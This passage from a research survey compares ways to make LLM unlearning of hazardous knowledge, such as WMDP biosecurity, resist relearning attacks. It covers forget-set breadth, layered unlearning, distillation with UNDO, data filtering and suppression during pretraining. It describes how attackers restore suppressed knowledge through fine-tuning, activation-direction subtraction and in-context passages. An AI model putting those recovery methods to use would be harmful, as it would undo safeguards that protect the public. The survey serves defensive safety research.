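A developer can also broaden the forget set that the method trains on. They can add more examples of the same facts (such as rewordings or translations), more facts from the same domain, or related benign material, such as ordinary virology alongside the parts that would help a weapon maker. Extra rewordings need not reduce capability, because the developer isn't trying to remove any more knowledge. Adding benign material does reduce capability, because the developer is deliberately removing harmless knowledge as well.

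A broader forget set might make recovery harder for two reasons. A model trained on one wording per fact may learn only to avoid that wording, so including more wordings could help. An attacker who lacks the forgotten facts can also train on related facts that the model still knows, and a broader set leaves fewer of those. But a broader set overlaps more with knowledge worth keeping. The model may also suppress all the forgotten facts through one shared mechanism. Relearning any of them would then bring back the rest, so each added fact would be another one the attacker could use to recover the whole set.

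### More examples of the same facts

Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* that forgetting and retaining have to generalize differently. The forget set is a short list of facts, but the model must lose each one no matter how a user asks about it. The retain set represents everything else the model knows, which is too much to list, so its examples have to show where forgetting should stop.

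The SUITE dataset covers four topics with 25 facts each, including the 1986 Challenger disaster. The training data contains direct questions ("How many seconds after lift-off did Challenger break apart?") and reverse ones ("Which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off?"). The test adds indirect questions that never name the topic. A fact counts as forgotten only if no version of any question gets the model to state it.

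The next table compares training on SUITE with training on a narrower set, which has only direct questions and a coarser choice of retain data. The model is Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and the topic is the Challenger disaster.

| Method | Facts still revealed, narrow data (%) | Facts still revealed, SUITE (%) | Retain accuracy, narrow data (%) | Retain accuracy, SUITE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100 | 100 | 51.1 | 51.1 |
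| Gradient difference | 16 | 4 | 23.8 | 45.2 |
| NPO | 96 | 12 | 40.8 | 39.8 |
| PDU | 92 | 36 | 39.5 | 46.8 |
| RMU | 100 | 100 | 46.9 | 49.8 |
| JensUn | 12 | 0 | 45.7 | 49.1 |

With the broader data, every method except RMU caused more forgetting, and every method except NPO preserved more of the knowledge meant to be retained. More forgetting therefore didn't require more damage. But the forget questions and the retain data changed together, so the table doesn't show how much each contributed. NPO's improvement came mostly from reverse questions, which the narrow set lacks.

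The relearning attacks compare unlearning methods applied to SUITE, not SUITE with the narrower data. Models first unlearned all four topics together, and the attacker then trained them on the developer's retain set. The best method was JensUn++, a version of JensUn that also trains the model to break off and refuse partway through an answer. After the attack, three models revealed 11%, 12% and 23% of the facts when unlearned with JensUn++, and 18%, 20% and 45% when unlearned with the next-best method.

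A much smaller change had a larger effect. In a test on the Challenger facts alone, Peleg and colleagues trained the model to begin its refusal with "Unfortunately, I" instead of "I". The share of facts revealed after relearning fell from 48% to 16%, while MMLU scores differed by half a point. The drop amounts to eight facts in one pair of runs, but neither the breadth of the forget set nor damage to the model's capabilities explains it.

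Translation is another way to add examples of the same facts. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen2.5-7B about TOFU's invented authors in five languages, then made it unlearn 1% of them in one or more of those languages. The table shows how closely the model's answers about the forgotten authors match the true ones in meaning, where 100 is a full match.

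| Language of the question | Before unlearning | After unlearning in English | In English, German and Russian | In all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 95 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| German | 95 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Russian | 97 | 78 | 0 | 0 |
| Turkish | 92 | 43 | 13 | 1 |
| Chinese | 100 | 92 | 32 | 1 |

In Xiang and colleagues' experiment, a model that had unlearned in English alone still answered almost perfectly in Chinese. Unlearning in all five languages removed the answers in every language, and scores on the remaining authors fell by only one point in each. More languages probably also meant more training steps, so the unlearning may have been stronger as well as broader. Xiang and colleagues report no relearning attack, so the extra languages may have widened the forgetting without making it harder to reverse.

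### More facts from the same domain

Adding facts from a domain to the forget set often makes no visible difference before an attack. In *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025) made Zephyr-7B unlearn WMDP's subjects with either the full forget set or a random 5% of it. The "coreset" in the title is a small part of a dataset that works as well as the whole.

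| Method and subject | WMDP accuracy, full set (%) | WMDP accuracy, 5% (%) | MMLU, full set (%) | MMLU, 5% (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, biosecurity | 30.5 | 28.0 | 57.5 | 56.7 |
| NPO, biosecurity | 25.9 | 27.5 | 52.2 | 54.1 |
| RMU, cybersecurity | 26.4 | 26.7 | 57.9 | 57.9 |
| NPO, cybersecurity | 31.8 | 32.8 | 56.8 | 57.2 |

The small sets need more passes. With 1% of the biosecurity data, RMU needed over 70 passes to match one pass over the full set. That is roughly as much training as one pass over 70% of the data, so repeating the same examples seems to substitute for training on more varied ones.

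Pal and colleagues also used a language model to pick out the words in the small sets that were most closely tied to biosecurity. Unlearning on those words alone produced most of the effect. RMU may therefore depend mainly on signs that a text is about biosecurity, in which case adding more documents makes little difference.

They tested relearning only with unrelated data, fine-tuning the NPO models on up to 600 school mathematics problems or news items. All the models recovered some of the knowledge, and in some cases those unlearned on small forget sets recovered it faster and more fully than those unlearned on larger ones. The gap was clearest for biosecurity knowledge after training on mathematics. They suggest this is because relearning can overpower unlearning when the attacker has more data than the developer used.

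This is some evidence that breadth helps, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. On biosecurity, NPO lowered MMLU by 6.3 points with the full set and by 4.4 points with the 5% set, so the more robust model also lost more capability, as the trade-off view would predict. The number of passes over each document may also have affected the result.

Chen and colleagues' comparison of pruning with RMU at equal utility comes closer to isolating the effect of the number of facts, because they repeated it with forget sets covering 1%, 5% and 10% of TOFU's fictitious authors. At a utility of about 0.52, recovery under RMU was lower for the two larger sets than for the smallest, while recovery under pruning was highest for the largest set. But the test facts changed with the forget set, and a method probably has to be applied more strongly to cause the same loss of utility when it targets fewer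 authors.

None of these experiments varies breadth alone while holding capability cost fixed. A clean test would unlearn the same group of facts in two models, by itself in one and together with other facts from its domain in the other. The developer would choose settings that reduce capability equally in both models, and the attacker would use the same data on both.

### One suppression mechanism or several

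Xiang and colleagues found direct evidence that forgotten facts share a mechanism. They wanted to recover a model's knowledge of a group of authors it had unlearned. They took a copy of the original model, which knew all the authors, and made it unlearn a different group. They measured how the copy's activations differed from the original's at each layer on the same questions, and subtracted that difference from the activations of the model that had unlearned the target group. This restored about 50% of the lost knowledge in Qwen2.5-7B and 90% in Gemma2-9B, without changing any weights. Subtracting random directions restored much less.

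The method uses no answers about the target authors, so unlearning one group must push activations in much the same direction as unlearning another. Xiang and colleagues chose the strength of the correction by testing it on the forgotten questions, so the figures are closer to an upper limit than to what an attacker could expect. The model learned these facts in fine-tuning, so they may be easier to suppress than knowledge from its original training.

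If one mechanism is the weakness, a developer could try to build several. Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, divide the forget set at random into groups called folds. With three folds, A, B and C, training has three stages:

1. Unlearn A, while training the model to keep B, C and the retain set.
2. Unlearn A and B, while keeping C and the retain set.
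3. Unlearn A, B and C, while keeping the retain set.

The first stage makes the model suppress A but not B or C. The second adds a mechanism that suppresses A and B, and the third adds one that suppresses all three. Relearning C should remove only the third mechanism, leaving A and B suppressed. Relearning A should remove all three mechanisms, so B and C return as well. The stages therefore mainly protect earlier folds when later ones are relearned. In some tests, the model instead seemed to form a separate mechanism for each fold, which also protects later folds when earlier ones are relearned.

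The final forget set is the same as in ordinary unlearning, so this tests how a developer covers a broad set, not the effect of breadth itself. Qian and colleagues tried this method on Zephyr-7B with WMDP, parts of MMLU, and Years, the set of historical dates. In each held-out attack, they retrained the model on some folds and tested it on the others. The table shows accuracy after retraining on a single fold, averaged over three pairs of folds.

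| Facts | Fold relearned → fold tested | RMU, attack with questions (%) | Layered RMU, attack with questions (%) | RMU, attack with raw text (%) | Layered RMU, attack with raw text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Later → earlier | 41 | 30 | 47 | 41 |
| WMDP | Earlier → later | 44 | 47 | 47 | 52 |
| MMLU | Later → earlier | 52 | 34 | 64 | 46 |
| MMLU | Earlier → later | 50 | 52 | 64 | 63 |
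| Years | Later → earlier | 56 | 37 | 58 | 36 |
| Years | Earlier → later | 55 | 49 | 58 | 50 |

Layering protected the earlier folds on all three sets of facts. It gave the later folds some protection on Years and none on WMDP or MMLU. Retain accuracy stayed within one point of ordinary RMU's, so the extra robustness came with almost no measured loss of capability. Giving each fold its own random target in RMU, without the stages, did not consistently help, which suggests that the staging produced the resistance.

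Layering also helped SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO. On WMDP, layering lowered average accuracy after the attack from 51% to 42% and protected folds in both directions. Retain accuracy was two points lower than without layering.

Testing only with multiple-choice questions would have overstated how well layered RMU resists relearning. On WMDP and MMLU, training on raw text recovered more than training on questions, with both ordinary and layered RMU. On Years, the two attacks differed by at most three points. On WMDP, layering's benefit for earlier folds was 11 points when the attack used questions and 7 when it used raw text. With four folds, the benefit could disappear. Relearning the second fold from raw text raised accuracy on the first to 51% with layering and 47% without it, compared with 29% and 46% when relearning from questions.

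Other attacks might weaken the layered methods further. Qian and colleagues used one learning rate throughout. It broke the ordinary methods, but another rate might work better against the layered ones. They also always gave the attacker whole folds. Someone with only part of fold A could probably recover the rest, because every mechanism that covers one fact in A covers the others. A developer could put the most dangerous facts in A, but they would then be protected only if the attacker had none of them. Adding folds also makes training harder, since the model must learn to tell every pair of folds apart, and four folds already make six pairs.

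### Neighbouring benign material

Adding benign neighbours to the forget set might remove intact knowledge that an attacker could build on, but it might also make the attack easier. Ordinary virology texts are public, and if the model suppresses them through the same mechanism as the hazardous facts, training on those texts could restore both. Qian and colleagues found a similar effect in a small classifier, where relearning one group of points restored another more readily when the groups overlapped. None of the four studies of forget sets in this section deliberately unlearns benign neighbours and then runs a relearning attack.

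Peleg and colleagues show that forgetting can spread to related facts by accident. After training on the narrower data, models lost much of their knowledge about the space shuttle Challenger that did not concern the disaster, such as the year of its first flight. The original model answered 44% of questions about these facts correctly, and the unlearned models answered between 0% and 16%.

RMU was among the methods that fell to 0%. It also produced gibberish on ten unrelated questions containing the word "Challenger", including one about a car, but gave readable answers when the word was written with a lowercase c. Despite this damage to the benign knowledge closest to its target, each of the 25 facts about the disaster still came out under at least one wording of the question.

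## Paying with computation instead of capability

The retrained reference, which never saw the forget set, shows that a model can relearn slowly without being less capable. An attacker has to teach it the knowledge from scratch, yet it has every ability that the rest of its training data supports. Turning a model that already has the knowledge into one like this is difficult, and several groups have tried to do it by using more computation.

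The argument applies only if a developer can separate dangerous knowledge from useful knowledge in the data. If the same documents teach a dangerous technique and a useful one, a reference model retrained without them learns neither and is itself less capable. The argument also doesn't establish how much computation it takes to get such a model.

### Identical outputs, different weights

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether a trained model becomes robust once it behaves exactly like the retrained reference. They trained a model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and a reference on English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its next-token probabilities matched the reference's almost perfectly in both languages. When they trained both models on Korean, the fine-tuned model learned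 it much faster. A third model, trained from random weights to match the reference's outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the reference did. They found the same pattern in a model with 300 million weights that had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

Before the attack, the three models gave almost the same outputs, so capability cost can't explain the difference in robustness. Fine-tuning had changed the bilingual model only enough to suppress its Korean, whereas the new network had never learned any.

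Distillation means training one model, the student, to match the output probabilities of another, the teacher. A student that starts from random weights can learn only what the teacher's outputs reveal, so a teacher may be suitable even if its weights still contain the unwanted knowledge, as long as its outputs don't reveal it. Lee and colleagues made their teachers with ordinary unlearning methods, namely gradient difference, RMU and MaxEnt. MaxEnt pushes predictions on the forget set towards equal probability for every token. When an attacker had 500 steps and the best of ten learning rates, the students relearned much more slowly than their teachers, and some came close to the reference.

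The method needs labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data, because only the unlearning step uses them, but it needs a good teacher. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU cut the teacher's accuracy on addition and subtraction from 87.5% to about 62%, and the teacher still got 6.8% of multiplication and division problems right. With MaxEnt, these figures were about 80% and 1.3%. RMU damaged the teacher more than MaxEnt did, and its student was also less robust to relearning.

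### Damaging a model and then repairing it

Distilling into a new network means training it from scratch. To save some of that computation, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which has three steps:

1. Apply an ordinary unlearning method. The result is the teacher.
2. Make the student by mixing the teacher's weights with random ones: θ_student = (1 − α) · θ_teacher + α · β · N
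3. Distil the teacher's outputs into the damaged student until it regains at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain set, or has seen the whole pretraining corpus once.

N is a set of random weights like those a new network starts with, and β sets their size. The mixing factor α runs from 0 to 1 and sets how much of the old model the noise destroys. If α and β are both 1, the student is a new network. If β is 0, the second step only shrinks the weights. In the experiments, α affected robustness and training time much more than β did.

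Lee and colleagues scored robustness from 0 (no more robust than the teacher) to 1 (as robust as the retrained reference). Raising α made the student more robust but lengthened its repair. In the language experiment, robustness rose roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, and even an α of 0.2 helped noticeably. In arithmetic, α had to reach about 0.55 before it made a meaningful difference. At 0.6, the repair used about 35% of the pretraining corpus for language and 20% for arithmetic. The strongest settings matched the retrained reference with 60% to 80% of the computation of retraining.

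Computation repairs the damage from the noise but not the damage from the unlearning step, because the student learns from the unlearned teacher. MaxEnt barely changed the English loss, which rose from 4.94 to 4.99, but it lowered accuracy on addition and subtraction by about eight points. A student that regains 95% of the arithmetic teacher's accuracy could therefore score as low as 76%, compared with 87.5% for the original model.

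The results were weaker on WMDP, where Lee and colleagues used the open model Gemma-2-2B. UNDO slowed relearning of both biosecurity and cybersecurity knowledge, even under the most effective of several attacks. But MMLU accuracy was 4.88% lower on average, and other methods offered a similar balance between robustness and capability. The next table shows how MMLU accuracy after repair depended on α.

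| α | MMLU after repair (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55 |
| 0.25 | 49 |
| 0.35 | 37 |
| 0.6 | 25 |

At 0.6, the setting that worked well in the small models, Gemma was at chance after its repair. Lee and colleagues attribute this to too little training, since they repaired the model with only 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the two trillion in its original training. If Gemma needed the same share of its corpus as the small models, the repair would take 400 to 700 billion tokens, over a thousand times as many. A developer without enough computation for that ends up with a less capable model.

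### Why this repair does not bring the knowledge back

Retain-only fine-tuning often restores forgotten knowledge, but UNDO's repair doesn't. The toy example with the capitals suggests one reason for the difference. There, repairing the shared concept g brought back the forgotten answer, g × s, because its specific link s was still intact.

UNDO also damages s. Suppose unlearning has only hidden the forgotten answer, so g, s and the retained answer's own link t are all still 1. With α = 0.6 and β = 0, the noise step shrinks each to 0.4. Training on the retained answer raises g and t back to 1 but gives no gradient on s, so the forgotten answer returns to only 0.4, or 1 − α in general. This fits the finding that larger α made the models more robust, and it explains why a lightly damaged student would still relearn quickly.

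The training targets differ too. Lee and colleagues distilled on the whole corpus, including Korean text and multiplication problems. On that material, the teacher's outputs contained almost no information about the right answers, so the student learned to make the same uninformative predictions. An attacker who fine-tunes on ordinary Korean text trains the model to predict the actual next words.

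UNDO damages every weight with noise, so its selectivity comes from the repair, which rebuilds only what the teacher shows. Siddiqui and colleagues' Weight Distortion works similarly in image classifiers, with retained pictures in place of a teacher. Neither method should help when a retained ability needs the same specific link as the forgotten one, since the repair would then have to rebuild s.

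### Leaving the knowledge out of the training data

A developer who hasn't yet trained the model can avoid both unlearning and repair by filtering its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with models of 6.9 billion weights, each trained on 550 billion tokens. Their stronger filter dropped every document with at least two terms from a list drawn from WMDP's biology papers. This removed 8.4% of documents from the main part of training and 9.4% from a final stage of 50 billion tokens. For the weaker filter, a small language model checked the flagged documents in the final stage and kept the harmless ones, so that stage lost only 5.0%.

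Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training. O'Brien and colleagues trained all the models on the same number of tokens, repeating some data to replace what the filters removed. They saw no drop in performance on MMLU without its biology subjects, or on three tests of common sense and reading comprehension.

O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by training them on two passes over WMDP's biology papers, about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens in total. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout, whereas earlier defences had failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't improve the filtered models' hazardous knowledge, though it quickly undid Circuit Breakers. These results are the best evidence at a realistic scale that a model can be both capable and slow to relearn. The models were still weak for their size, because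 the team stopped training once the unfiltered one reached about 50% on WMDP biosecurity.

*Deep Ignorance* filters whole documents, which also discards harmless passages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They treated medicine as the unwanted subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. For the same loss of medical knowledge, filtering tokens did less damage to knowledge of biology than filtering documents. An unfiltered model matched the largest token-filtered model on medical text with one 7,000th of the training computation, and matched the document-filtered model with about one 30th. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams and showed no noticeable loss in subjects outside biology and medicine.

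Both groups depend on a classifier to find the unwanted text. When Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some labels, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing more text, but more aggressive filters made the models worse at everything, so poor labels bring back the trade-off with capability.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, try to avoid the capability cost by using more computation. Texts labelled as covering the unwanted subject can change only a small group of reserved weights, as in Wybitul and colleagues' most separated models. The developer sets those weights to zero after training. Texts that the classifier missed also tend to change mainly the reserved weights, so the method tolerates labelling errors better than filtering does.

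Shilov and colleagues used this method to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. An attacker needed 92 million tokens to bring biology back to the level of an ordinary model, the same number as for a strict filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. For RMU, the attacker needed only 13 million. The method also removed more biology than either of the two filters they tested when performance on neighbouring subjects was equal, but it made learning everything else 6% less compute-efficient.

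### Suppression during pretraining

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with unlearning during pretraining. They removed the fifth of the training text that was most medical. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one gradient-ascent step on the most medical documents they had removed. This added only about 2% to the number of training steps.

The table shows their results for models with about one billion weights. The first three columns give the change in loss relative to an unfiltered model, where higher means worse. The last column shows how many tokens of medical research text an attacker needed to match the unfiltered model's loss on such text. The RMU model also had filtered training data.

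| Method | General questions | Biology questions | Medical questions | Tokens to relearn (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +0.03 | +0.44 | +1.27 | 0.10 |
| Token filtering | +0.12 | +1.01 | +3.04 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +0.16 | +1.13 | +4.69 | 0.15 |
| Document filtering with suppression | +0.16 | +0.59 | +4.09 | 2.09 |

After suppression during pretraining, relearning took about 20 times as much text as it did after filtering alone. RMU did more damage to performance on biology and the same damage on general questions, but it added little robustness. Every method did some harm to performance on biology, the subject closest to medicine, so using more computation hadn't fully separated the two subjects.

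Glarou and Jaggi also varied the strength of suppression. At first, stronger suppression made relearning much slower with only a small rise in general loss. Beyond some point, it caused much more general damage and hardly slowed relearning further. Larger models consistently gained more resistance to relearning for the same general loss.

Doing more damage to a model's capabilities can fail to make unlearning more robust. An optimizer such as AdamW keeps running averages of past gradients, and Glarou and Jaggi kept separate averages for ordinary training and suppression. When the two shared their averages in a model with 224 million weights, loss on biology abstracts rose by 54.1 instead of 2.0. Yet relearning took only 2.5 times as much text as after filtering alone, compared with 3.4 times with separate averages. Most of the extra loss on medical text disappeared in the attacker's first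 few steps. These figures come from a single fine-tuning seed, but the gap in damage is very large.

The token counts in the table are far smaller than the 305 million that O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood, mainly because the experiments used different criteria for a successful attack. Glarou and Jaggi's attacker only had to match the loss that the unfiltered model had on medical research text before any fine-tuning. Some of the improvement probably came from learning the style of research papers, which takes few examples. Rathi and Radford used the same kind of criterion, and in their experiment document filtering took only 1.5 times as many tokens to undo as RMU, while token filtering took 13 times as many. The ratios within each experiment are therefore more informative than the raw counts.

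### Measuring the delay

Tran and Woo propose a score for how slowly a model relearns, which they call relearning convergence delay. It adds up the model's excess error over the whole attack:

RCD = Σ (error after t steps of relearning − error of a fully trained model), for t from 0 to K

The score reflects the whole relearning curve. It is near zero if the model recovers immediately and high if the model keeps performing poorly for a long time.

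But the score combines the speed of relearning with the initial error. Suppose one model starts with an excess error of 0.9 and another with 0.5, and both errors halve at every step. Over a long attack, the first model scores 1.8 and the second 1.0, although they relearn at the same rate. A ruined model can therefore score well. In one experiment with image classifiers, an earlier method called SalUn got a high score but classified only 57% of the retained training images correctly, compared with 93% for a retrained reference model.

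The noise and weight decay in Tran and Woo's unlearning method come from the same idea. They proved that under gradient descent, the delay can be no larger than the starting excess error multiplied by the condition number, the same curvature ratio that BECON raises. New networks tend to have high condition numbers, so the method repeatedly moves the weights part of the way back towards random ones:

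θ_new = α · θ_old + (1 − α) · (new random weights)

Here α is the share of the old weights kept at each step, the reverse of its meaning in UNDO. With α = 0.99, a hundred of these steps without training would leave about 37% of the original weights. Because each step draws new noise, the noise largely cancels out and the process mostly shrinks the weights. The method trains on the retain set at the same time, whereas UNDO does all its damage first and then repairs it.

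In the image classifiers, this kept 88% accuracy on the retained images in the same experiment and made relearning slow. It didn't slow relearning in Stable Diffusion, an image generator that had to stop producing nude images. Adding noise to an existing unlearning method lowered its score from 538 to 524, and also adding gradient ascent lowered it to 517, so both changes made relearning faster. Tran and Woo suspect the Adam optimizer is the cause, since their theory assumes gradient descent. The theory also assumes a convex loss, which neural networks don't have, and it gives an upper limit on the delay, which can't guarantee a long one.

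### Costs and gaps that remain

The amount of computation needed depends on when the developer decides to remove the knowledge. Filtering the data before training takes little computation, but a developer who discovers a problem afterwards has to train again from scratch. Distillation can be used on a finished model, though at frontier scale even a fifth of the original training would be a very large amount of computation. Lee and colleagues point out that many developers already distil large models into smaller ones to make them cheaper to run. If they unlearned first, the extra computation would be small, but only the smaller model would become robust.

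Distillation can also pass on knowledge the teacher was supposed to have unlearned. The student learns the teacher's probabilities for all possible next tokens, and the teacher may still rank a forgotten fact highly in some innocent context. Lee and colleagues had trouble making good teachers for WMDP. The unlearning methods could separate the forget and retain texts by irrelevant differences, so their effects often didn't carry over to the test questions. They had to rewrite both sets of texts as questions and answers in the same format.

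A model that never learned the knowledge can still use it when someone supplies it. The filtered models answered well when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage containing the answer to each question. Circuit Breakers prevented this, but no defence they tested withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passages. Filtering also seems poorly suited to preventing tendencies such as toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because a model needs no precise facts to be toxic, whereas hazardous biology comes from a small set of documents.

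Rathi and Radford warn that a large enough model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses, or from material it finds with a search tool. In their experiments, filtering became more effective as models grew, but the largest had 1.8 billion weights, so the trend could reverse in larger models.

A determined attacker can also use more computation. O'Brien and colleagues' attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors. They expect good training data to be harder to get than computation, since WMDP's datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make. Glarou and Jaggi's attacker eventually undid every defence. Even for the most resistant one-billion-weight model, training on text amounting to 0.01% of its pretraining data was enough.
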